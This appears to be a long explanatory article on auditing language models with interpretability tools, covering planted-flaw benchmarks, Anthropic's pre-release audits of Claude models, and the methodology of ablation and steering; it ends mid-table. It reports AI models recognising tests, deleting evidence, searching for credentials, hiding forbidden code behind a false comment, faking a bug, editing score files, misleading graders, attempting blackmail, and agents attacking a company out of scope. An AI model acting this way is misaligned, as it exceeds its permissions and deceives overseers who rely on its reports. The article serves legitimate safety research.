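Tests with planted flaws also tend to give inspectors hints. People in the trojan survey chose from eight possible triggers and looked at images made for the correct planted class. The researchers who tested SHIFT had built the biased data, so they knew to expect gender features. The agents in *Pando* looked for a rule about ten named fields, and the clinical auditor began with ten examples of the bias. The agent in AuditBench had to propose the behaviour itself, but it had been told that there was one. The human teams in the 2025 game came closer to a realistic audit, because they didn't know the objective or how the model had acquired it.

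Hints make success rates look better than they would be in practice, but they don't necessarily spoil comparisons between tools, because every inspector in a test gets the same ones. Real auditors often have hints too. A hospital that buys a medical model has good reason to check for racial bias, even if nobody has complained. But hints may help some tools more than others. An SAE can list hundreds of features, and someone who knows to look for gender can quickly pick out the relevant ones. Someone who doesn't know what to look for must consider them all, and looking inside a model is supposed to be most valuable in that situation.

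These tests also measure misses much better than false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty as long as the tenth is right. In a real audit, somebody would have to spend time checking each wrong guess, and the model might have no serious flaw at all. Adding unaltered models to the test would help, but it would still be hard to say which guesses were wrong, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks that Llama already had. An agent that misses the planted behaviour may still have found a real one.

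## What developers found inside models before release

A developer auditing its own new model looks for real misbehaviour but, unlike AuditBench's builders, has no answer key. Developers publish their findings in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model and describe how they tested it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed accounts of looking inside models before release, and its own staff chose which cases to describe.

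### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested it on 100 honeypots, staged scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, an AI assistant has broken its company's rules and a scan is about to reveal this, but a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100, but in more than 80% of its answers it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so the perfect score might not carry over to real use. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested (Fortune, 2025).

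Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests based on a model's internals. The researchers began with model diffing, the method OpenAI had used on GPT-4o. They trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared the final model with an earlier snapshot. Features for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text were among the ten that increased most on the honeypots. The researchers measured features only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests couldn't explain the increase. Features barely changed on ordinary documents.

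The researchers then steered against 14 directions that might represent recognition of a test, suppressing them at every token. Ten of the directions were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers recorded the activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario". If the two sets of activations were (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), the direction for "fictional rather than real" would be their difference, (0.8, 0, 0.2).

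| Test | Answers that mention a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but for most directions misbehaviour either did not increase or rose to at most 5%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. This caused no misaligned actions, so the increase is unlikely to be a general effect of disturbing the model. The highest misbehaviour rate was still below the roughly 11% that the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored on the same honeypots without steering.

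Anthropic gives two other possible explanations. A direction might combine recognition of a test with something about ethics, although the wording of the prompt pairs makes that less likely. Steering might also have made the model reason worse. In the maintenance-window scenario, the steered model did its routine tasks, then deleted the incriminating files without discussing the deletion, which is unusual for this kind of misbehaviour.

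The researchers also checked how well four of the features predicted behaviour when they didn't intervene. They used the earlier snapshot because the final model gave too few answers that didn't mention a test, and they sampled ten answers to each of the 100 prompts. Among the answers that didn't mention a test, the features separated good from bad behaviour only slightly better than chance. Recognising tests does affect this model's behaviour, but these features explain only a small part of why it misbehaves sometimes and not other times.

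A simpler method pointed the same way without using any features. It exaggerates the difference between the scores that two models give to each possible next token:

amplified score = new score + α · (new score − old score)

If the word "test" scores 2 in the old model and 3 in the new one, then with α = 1 its amplified score is 4. Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 led to more mentions of testing, including in a scenario where Sonnet 4.5 itself hadn't mentioned it.

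### Incidents in Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners for defensive work because it was too good at breaking into computer systems for a general release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model covers specific incidents in much more detail. The researchers had begun to monitor SAE features across large numbers of transcripts from training. They chose concepts in advance, such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and found matching features by comparing texts with and without each concept. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set. An AI system then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those where, for example, the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

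At this threshold, each feature flags about one transcript in a hundred even if nothing is wrong, so the later steps matter a lot. Anthropic published a few cases from this process and others that its staff investigated separately. The cases involved early versions of the model.

| What the model did | What the transcript shows | What the internal tools added |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for files about how its task would be scored | The search commands | An active feature for strategic manipulation |
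| Ran system commands through an application finder during a browser task | The workaround | Features for snooping and for bypassing security |
| Emptied files because a bug had left it without a deletion tool | The plan to overwrite them | A feature for guilt over wrongdoing |
| Searched another program's memory for login credentials | The commands | Features for data leaks and unsafe code |
| Wrote code to gain forbidden permissions, which then disabled itself | A comment with a harmless reason for the clean-up | Features for concealment and a description of the clean-up as avoiding detection |
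| Used macros against instructions and set a variable claiming it hadn't | The variable, with no explanation | Descriptions of an attempt to mislead a grader |
| Deleted a test file and didn't report it | An argument that removing a file isn't modifying it | A feature for knowing rule-breaking, and descriptions that mention grading |

In all seven cases, the transcript already contained the unwanted action. The internal tools helped find some of the cases and provided evidence about motive, which is harder to check than the action itself. In the self-disabling code, for instance, the model wrote in a comment that the clean-up would keep later file comparisons tidy. Anthropic calls this technically plausible, but the active features and the description of "cleanup to avoid detection" suggest that the comment was an excuse.

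In another incident, the model's written reasoning was enough to reveal a cover-up. The model had been told not to read database records containing the answer to its task, but it ran too broad a search and saw the answer anyway. It then submitted the leaked number with a wider margin of error than it needed, writing that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The features were most useful for understanding the earlier search. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote it, which suggests that the model found the answer by accident.

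The tools can also suggest different motives for the same behavior. When a safety filter stopped the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, the model wrote a workaround that left the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but a separate tool that describes activations in words suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic reconciles the two by interpreting the features as a sign that the model was getting around a check, not that it thought this was wrong. That interpretation is reasonable, but someone who saw only the features would probably have judged the model's motives more harshly.

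Steering had a similarly surprising effect on the search for credentials. A feature for unsafe and risky code had been active during the search, but amplifying it and suppressing it both made the search less common. Amplifying it made the model more likely to call the task unsafe and refuse to continue, while suppressing it led the model to try ordinary methods instead. The researchers suspect that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad.

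More surprisingly, Anthropic found that directions for emotions inside the model influenced destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete. Anthropic had derived these directions by comparing activations on stories about characters who felt each emotion. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration or paranoia, or towards a "cautious" or "perfectionist" character, had the opposite effect. Without steering, the positive directions also tended to be more active just before a destructive action than before a harmless pause for thought.

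The audit was less successful at explaining where the misbehaviour came from. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions had become more common later in training, but the researchers couldn't trace this to particular features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, so a rise in its activation didn't mean the same thing at different stages. In some cases they learned more by searching the training data for key phrases and commands from the unwanted behaviour, which turned up examples that had directly rewarded it.

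### Descriptions in ordinary language

The descriptions in these cases came from an activation verbalizer, a language model that receives the activations at one token and writes a short account of what they represent. Anthropic had earlier called its version an activation oracle, the name also used for the tools in AuditBench, but renamed it because its training doesn't use a set of questions and correct answers.

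Anthropic explains how this kind of learning can work in its research on natural language autoencoders. A verbalizer V turns an activation vector h into text, and a second model, the reconstructor R, tries to recover the vector from that text alone:

text = V(h)

ĥ = R(text)

Training improves both models together so that ĥ becomes more similar to h. The setup resembles an SAE, but with words in place of the list of feature strengths. The text is uninformative at first and improves along with the reconstruction as training continues.

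A good reconstruction shows that the text as a whole carries information about the activations, but individual statements in the text can still be false. Anthropic warns in the Mythos card that verbalizers can invent details, so its researchers put more trust in ideas that recur across many tokens. In the deleted test file case, ideas about grading appeared in the descriptions of about 10% of the tokens, although the model never mentioned grading in its text. The researchers found no SAE feature for awareness of a grader and suspect the SAE was too small to have learned one. They didn't test whether this unstated awareness affected what the model did.

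They also used the verbalizer to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it. They removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring, then examined the activations just before each reply. They found no sign of recognition in 83.0% of replies, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and recognition in 7.6%, mostly unspoken. They found recognition in only seven of about 2,700 replies from real coding sessions inside the company. This is a useful check on false alarms, but those sessions were mostly less dramatic than the tests, and Anthropic notes that the tool might raise more false alarms in real situations with higher stakes.

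As a second measure, the researchers built a probe, which here means a direction that separates prompts framed as tests from similar prompts without that framing. Its scores were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. Nobody knows which replies involved recognizing a test, so we can't tell which tool was wrong.

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, using three directions derived from pairs of prompts. The model became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse, but its deception and power-seeking changed little. It still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without steering.

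The company used the same kind of internal monitoring on Claude Opus 4.7, and the problem it was watching for has grown. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. So far the effects on behaviour have been modest. A commentary on the verbalizer research, *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that the tool detected recognition of a test on 26% of the problems in an ordinary coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

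### The Jacobian lens and a faked bug

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, the tool that Wang, Bau and Wallace later tried on biased medical models. It gives a list of single words instead of a description, and nobody has to train a model to write them. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change to the activation vector h at one token changes the vector h_final in the last layer, at that token and later ones. They averaged these rates of change over positions in 1,000 texts to get a table of numbers, J, and used it to score every token in the model's vocabulary:

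J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

scores = W · norm(J · h)

Here "norm" is a rescaling step, and W is the model's own table for turning its last layer into scores for the next token.

Suppose h is (1, 3). In the last layer, the first number supports the word "fake" and the second supports "code". The older logit lens skips J and would rank "code" first, by 3 to 1. But suppose the later layers, on average, double the first number and halve the second. Then J · h is (2, 1.5), and "fake" comes first. Averaging over many texts shows which words an activation generally makes the model likely to produce, not just its effect in one sentence.

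Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the patterns that a few of these word directions can form together. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a companion post for general readers, describes one test of whether the model uses the J-space. Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. It answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the J-space although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with "ant", Claude answered 6. When they removed the J-space's most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently but lost almost all its ability to reason in several steps.

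The researchers applied the lens to cases from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model's task was to find a kernel bug, a fault in the core of an operating system. It found none, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" was among the lens's top words at the comma where the model's reasoning turned towards this plan. "Fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception, and remained while the model went back and forth between fabricating a bug and trying again honestly.

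The lens therefore gave an earlier sign than the text did. But the model also wavered in its written reasoning, so a person reading it could probably have caught the plan. The lens would help more where the text gives no warning. In another Opus 4.6 case, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit. In a third case, the model had one of its own subordinate agents approve an action and then treated the approval as a person's. The lens's top words there included "fake" and "fraud".

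After reading the words in a blackmail scenario with Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 tokens related to artificial situations, such as "fictional" and "benchmark". The model then mentioned a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180. This agrees with the earlier suppression experiment on the same model. In the other 167 runs, the model still didn't attempt blackmail, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on recognising the test.

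They also tried the lens on a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "trick" were common in the lens's output for this model and almost absent for a clean version, which is some reassurance about false alarms. However, many of these words had already appeared after the model trained on documents about cheating, before it learned to cheat through practice, so they may partly reflect the subject of its training and not only an intention to deceive.

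The lens can also miss things, because it can identify only single-token concepts and much of the model's processing bypasses the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French but still continued it in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass the J-space.

### Why developers use more than single features

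An auditor using an SAE has to hope that it learned the right feature, then find that feature among many others and interpret it correctly. Confidence in features declined in 2024 and 2025, according to a September 2026 overview of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Different teams' SAEs gave different features for the same model, many features were vaguer than their labels, and feature-based lie detectors generally did no better than simpler methods.

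Probes and directions derived from pairs of prompts avoid part of this problem because the researcher chooses the concept first. But they only work for concepts somebody thought to look for, and they may fail in contexts the example prompts didn't cover. Verbalizers and the Jacobian lens can reveal unexpected ideas without a list of labelled features. A verbalizer can also describe an action as meant to fool a grader, whereas separate features for "action" and "grader" wouldn't show how the two are related. But the verbalizer is another language model, and its description may be wrong.

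Anthropic still uses features. SAEs flagged the episodes in the Mythos training transcripts, and the newer tools helped interpret some of the other incidents. The company says it never used feature activations directly as a training signal. Astral Codex Ten explains why rewarding a model for not triggering a probe is risky. If a concept helps the model do its tasks, training may move the concept to a direction the probe doesn't measure.

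### Outside checks and other developers

Outsiders have examined the Jacobian lens more closely than the incidents. Anthropic released code for it and published several invited commentaries. One is by Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind and reproduced some of the findings on a model with public weights. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, during which Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. These checks support the method, but they can't confirm what Opus 4.6 was doing when it faked a bug.

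Google DeepMind has made such outside work easier. In December 2025 it released what Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. The company says it wants to find discrepancies between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state, which Anthropic also looked for in Mythos Preview. But publishing tools is different from reporting what they revealed in a particular model before its release.

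OpenAI's closest published work, on the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, went further than most of the Mythos cases in testing causes. But the researchers had produced the misalignment themselves by fine-tuning the model on bad advice, so they knew roughly what to look for. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, investigators learned a good deal just from the agents' written reasoning. One agent had written that the attack was outside the intended scope but that it should continue, because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. But there was so much text that, according to Axios, the outside investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

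Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in early September 2026 that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard". He said that auditors would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability, to keep up, but he did not claim that the existing tools are good enough. The findings on Sonnet 5 support his concern, since a model's behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model can recognise the test.

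## What happens when one unit is removed or amplified

Most claims that a unit causes a behaviour rest on ablation or steering. Anthropic's researchers, for example, suppressed directions linked to recognising a test and counted Claude's misaligned actions. If removing a unit stops a behaviour, the unit was necessary for it, at least on the inputs tested. If amplifying a unit starts a behaviour, that much activity is enough to produce it. Neither result implies the other. In Qwen and Gemma 2, for instance, the features that were best at making a well-behaved model malicious failed to repair models that training had made malicious.

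Researchers removing a unit must also choose whether to send the next layer a zero or the unit's average activation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two in networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, and found that averages did more damage than zeros. This is probably because many units in such networks are inactive on most pictures, so zero is a normal value for them. Zero would be unusual for a unit that always stays close to 5. Morcos and colleagues warn that fixing a unit at a value it almost never takes would probably hurt performance drastically. The experiment would then measure the harm from the unusual value as well as from the loss of the unit's information.

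### Two units that do the same job

Suppose a spam filter has three units. Unit A is active when an email mentions a prize, and unit B is active when it links to an unknown site. Active units have the value 1, and the filter flags the email if A + B is at least 1. Unit C responds to greetings and has no connection to the flag. Now suppose an email activates all three.

| Units set to zero | A + B | Does the filter flag the email? |
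|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | yes |
| A | 1 | yes |
| B | 1 | yes |
| C | 2 | yes |
| A and B | 0 | no |

Removing A, B or C alone leaves the flag in place, even though the flag depends entirely on A and B and not at all on C. If the rule instead requires A + B to be at least 2, removing either A or B stops the flag, so each seems responsible for the whole decision. The effects of single removals therefore can't be read as shares of responsibility, since for A and B they add up to 0% under the original rule and 200% under the new one.

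The result also depends on the input. When an email mentions a prize but contains no link, removing A alone stops the flag under the original rule. A researcher who tests varied emails is therefore more likely to notice what A does.

Removing units in pairs would settle this small case, but GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and if three units can each do the job alone, removing any two of them still changes nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead proposes removing a set of units already known to matter, then ranking the others by how much the effect of removing them has grown. In the spam filter, removing B changes nothing while A is present, but eliminates the whole flag once A is gone. Removing C changes nothing in either case. The method recovered the known backups in a much-studied part of GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John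 went to the shop, John gave a drink to". But it needs a starting set, and removing A alone wouldn't identify A as a member, since that changes nothing.

Biologists have met the same problem in mouse brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on mice that had to remember which movement to make next. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to the pattern that prepared the movement. When they silenced the area in both halves, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Evidently, either half could keep the plan and restore it in the other.

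### Selective units and average accuracy

A unit that responds to only one kind of picture looks important, and much of unit inspection consists of finding such units. Morcos and colleagues tested whether they really are more important. For each unit they calculated

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 4 / 8 = 0.5. A unit that is active for one class only has a selectivity of 1.

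Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much worse the network did on test pictures. They calculated the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it, which would be close to 1 if the most selective units were also the most important. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, it was 0.095. In the networks for small photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, but this came almost entirely from the early layers, and there was no relationship in later layers. A larger network trained on ImageNet gave a similar result. They suggested that methods based on highly selective units, or on generating the input that most activates a unit, may be misleading.

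Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks was an AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. No single removal in the three layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point, but for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

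The two studies are compatible because overall accuracy is an average over classes. A drop of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by 0.06 points. In a hypothetical network with 100 classes, removing a very selective unit lowers accuracy on one class by 50 points, and removing an unselective unit lowers accuracy on every class by 1 point. The overall losses are 0.5 and 1 point, so the unselective unit appears twice as important. Zhou and colleagues found in their own network that the more selective a unit was, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy and the more it hurt accuracy on the worst-affected class.

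Some class will always drop the most, so the largest of 365 drops is partly luck. The better evidence is that the classes the network got worse at match what the unit responds to. Without the waterfall unit, the network also did worse on fountains and hot springs. A few classes improved slightly after each removal, and these had no obvious connection with the unit.

A network rarely relies on a single unit to recognise a class. Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, whereas removing the same number of random units made almost no difference. The 2020 study *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* also found units with recognisable meanings whose manipulation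 changed a model's behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite this finding in arguing that a single neuron is sometimes the right thing to study.

Ablating units in a trained network can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes this point and instead trains networks with a penalty on selectivity. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results show that networks don't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can sometimes make them worse. This is consistent with the bed result, since the AlexNet with a bed unit relies on it to recognise bedrooms, but another network may recognise them without one. For someone looking for flaws, failing to find a unit for a cue is therefore poor evidence that the network ignores the cue.

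Anyone who repairs a classifier by removing a unit should check its accuracy on every class afterwards. A network that has lost its bed unit would pass a test of overall accuracy but still work poorly for a hostel-booking site, which needs it to recognize bedrooms.

### Later layers that make up for a loss

Networks differ in how well they tolerate the loss of units. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and found that these lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as more units were removed. They also trained 200 networks on the same correctly labelled photographs. The five that did best on new pictures withstood removals better than the five that did worst. If this holds more widely, removing one unit will tend to reveal least about the networks that perform best on new data.

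In language models, later parts can also respond to the removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on a different prompt, and measured the change in the score of the model's top-ranked next token. They removed whole attention or feed-forward layers, so their numbers don't apply directly to single neurons.

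McGrath and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring a part's importance. The direct effect is the change in the output when every other part keeps its original value. The total effect is the change when the others are free to respond, which is what ordinary ablation measures. So

total effect = direct effect + compensation

Suppose an attention layer adds 10 points to the score of "baseball". Removing the layer has a direct effect of −10. If later layers add 7 points as a result, the total effect is only −3, and a researcher who looks only at the total will underestimate the layer's contribution.

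These figures are close to those of McGrath and colleagues, who found that later layers restored about 70% of the score lost to removals in the middle layers. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed more after the removal. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less once the attention layer that had raised it was gone. This second response accounted for more of the compensation at deeper layers, and for almost all of it at layer 23 of 32.

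An earlier explanation for backups was dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that the network can't depend on any one of them. But this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favour networks with backups.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that what looks like repair may not involve any backup. Suppose a neuron adds 10 points to a token's score, and a later neuron always subtracts 4 points in response. If the first neuron is removed, the later one subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 6 points rather than the 10 predicted from the first neuron's direct effect. The model appears to have repaired 4 points of damage, although nothing has taken over the removed neuron's role. The paper tests this idea in four chat models from different families, including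 Gemma 2 9B, and in the same part of GPT-2 Small that *Conditional Co-Ablation* used.

Both processes can occur together. An attention component contains several heads, which work side by side and can each draw on different earlier tokens. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten information-retrieving heads, one after another, from Pythia-410M, a small open model. As they did, the backup heads' net contribution grew, while other heads that normally work against copying had less and less effect, and almost none by the tenth removal.

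The difference matters to someone trying to remove a harmful behaviour. A backup can keep the behaviour going, so the repair has to deal with the backup too. If removing the unit only reduced some opposition to the behaviour, the total effect understates what the unit contributed, but there is no second source of the behaviour to find.

If removing a unit changes nothing, the network can manage without that unit on the inputs tested and by the measure used. That is enough for an engineer deleting units to make a model smaller, but it doesn't show that the unit plays no part in a flaw. To show that, a researcher would also have to check the particular classes or prompts where the flaw appears, measure the unit's direct effect, and remove any likely backup units along with it.

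### Single weights that a model can't do without

Some removals, by contrast, make the whole model fail. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found language models that depend on as little as one weight, a much smaller part than a neuron. They measured accuracy on seven standard tests and perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, so lower is better.

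| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| One "super weight" set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight set to zero, its main activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight isn't the largest weight in the model. It sits in W₂, the output matrix of an early feed-forward component, where it multiplies an activation that is already unusually large. Later layers carry the resulting giant number forward almost unchanged, whatever the prompt. To find such weights, Yu and colleagues ran a single prompt and looked for a component with a spike in both its input and its output. The positions of the two spikes give the weight's row and column. Most of the models they examined had at most three super weights, and none had more than six.

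Restoring the giant activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so producing that activation isn't the weight's only function. Yu and colleagues also found that, given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the model without the super weight had "the" as its top prediction, at 9.0%. Removing the weight makes common words and punctuation more likely almost everywhere, but someone who tried only this prompt might conclude that the weight stores a fact about winter.

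A large effect from removing or amplifying a part shows that the model depends on that part, but not what the part does. Hu and colleagues distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role, and give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops the birds from singing properly, but after permanent damage to the same region their song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that the song does depend on.

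Researchers have since reported similar collapses in newer and larger models. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 language models and found that disabling as few as three neurons could ruin one. In Gemma 7B, disabling three raised perplexity from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹. The paper describes another case, in a model with 72 billion weights, as 3 neurons out of 1.1 billion. That model did collapse, but the fraction is less remarkable than it sounds, because the total can't refer to ordinary feed-forward neurons, which have thousands of weights each in a model of this size.

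*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that disabling four neurons is enough to break LLaVA-1.5-7b, a model that answers questions about pictures. Disabling four random neurons had a negligible effect. The same four neurons were critical whatever object the pictures showed, which suggests that the model depends on them to produce language in general and not for any particular subject.

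It is less clear how many models have such weak points. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) removed weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose at least several hundredfold in each. In five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they removed the two largest weights and saw no effect. They take this as evidence that not all models have such weak points. But Yu and colleagues had shown that most very large weights don't matter, so the critical weights in those five models may be elsewhere.

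Their results also show that the apparent damage depends on how it is measured. Removing two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.6 to 42,024 but lowered its accuracy on easy multiple-choice science questions only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model that can no longer write a sentence may still score the right answer above the other three.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that very few of these experts are critical. In a company blog post, *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) looked for single critical weights in several such models. Setting the candidate weights to zero stopped only one model, Qwen3-MoE, from writing coherent text. Wesel suggests that training which spreads tokens among the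 experts makes a model less dependent on any one weight, but he didn't test this.

Removing the bed unit harms performance on classes that involve beds and has little effect on most others, which is good evidence about its role, but removing a super weight harms nearly everything, so a particular error that appears afterwards is weak evidence about the weight's function. Researchers who report a large effect should therefore also test unrelated tasks and compare the result with that of removing other units of similar size and activity. The apparent repair of the 9.11 error lacked such a comparison.

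### Pushing a unit beyond its normal range

Amplifying a unit can reveal things that removing it can't. A backup that is inactive on ordinary inputs has no activity to remove, but a researcher can switch it on. Small changes can also show that a model's learned weights don't always give the highest accuracy. When Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors from 0 to 3, accuracy rose very slightly at some factors above 1.

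Amplifying a unit beyond its usual range can produce effects that never occur in normal use. Suppose a unit's activation h normally lies between 0 and 5, and a later unit computes ReLU(h − 10). The later unit outputs 0 on every ordinary input. If a researcher raises h to 20, the later unit outputs 10, which may change the network's answer. The researcher has found a real connection, but it plays no part in the network's usual behaviour.

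Steering also changes numbers it doesn't target. Before many of its calculations, a transformer rescales each token's vector, commonly by dividing every number by the square root of the vector's average squared value. For example, the two-number vector (3, 4) becomes (0.85, 1.13). If steering raises the first number to 30, the result is (1.40, 0.19). The second number is now less than a fifth of its size without steering and has lost most of its influence on the next layer. The answer may then change because steering weakened other information, not because of what the unit means.

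An online collection from October 2026 records one model's replies to "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 feed-forward neurons was pushed alone, first up and then down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model gave an identity other than an AI.

If amplifying a neuron makes the model claim to be a sailor, that doesn't establish that the neuron represents sailors or affects how the model normally describes itself. To find out, a researcher could record the neuron's range of activation on ordinary prompts, then amplify it by increasing amounts, starting within that range. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* similarly grades interventions on a scale where 1 leaves a neuron's signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. If the model claims to be a sailor only at activations the neuron never reaches by itself, the amplification has created a behaviour that the neuron wouldn't produce in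 ordinary use. If the claim appears within the normal range, the next step is to find prompts on which the model already talks like a sailor and see whether switching the neuron off makes it stop.

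## Measuring how much of a network the explanations cover

Checking what one neuron does over its normal range takes several experiments, so researchers who hope to explain a whole network one unit at a time need to track their progress. They use three easily confused measures: the share of units with an accurate label, the share of a layer's activity that the explained parts reconstruct, and the share of the model's behaviour that those parts predict.

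Suppose a layer has ten neurons and a researcher has correctly described nine of them. By the first measure, coverage is 90%. But if the activations of those nine each have a variance of 1 across inputs, and the tenth has a variance of 91, the nine account for only 9% of the variation in the layer's activity. They could account for all of the layer's contribution to the answer, if the next layer ignores the tenth neuron, or none of it, if the next layer uses only the tenth. The October 2026 claim that most neurons in large language models have one main meaning concerns the first measure, so it could be right even if coverage by the other two is low.

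### Scoring a description

To score their descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activations from its description alone. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 wrote each description from five excerpts of 64 tokens on which the neuron was highly active, and made its predictions on new text, as a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predictions p:

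score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are the averages. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose a neuron is active only on the word "Monday", but its description is "days of the week".

| Token | True activation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
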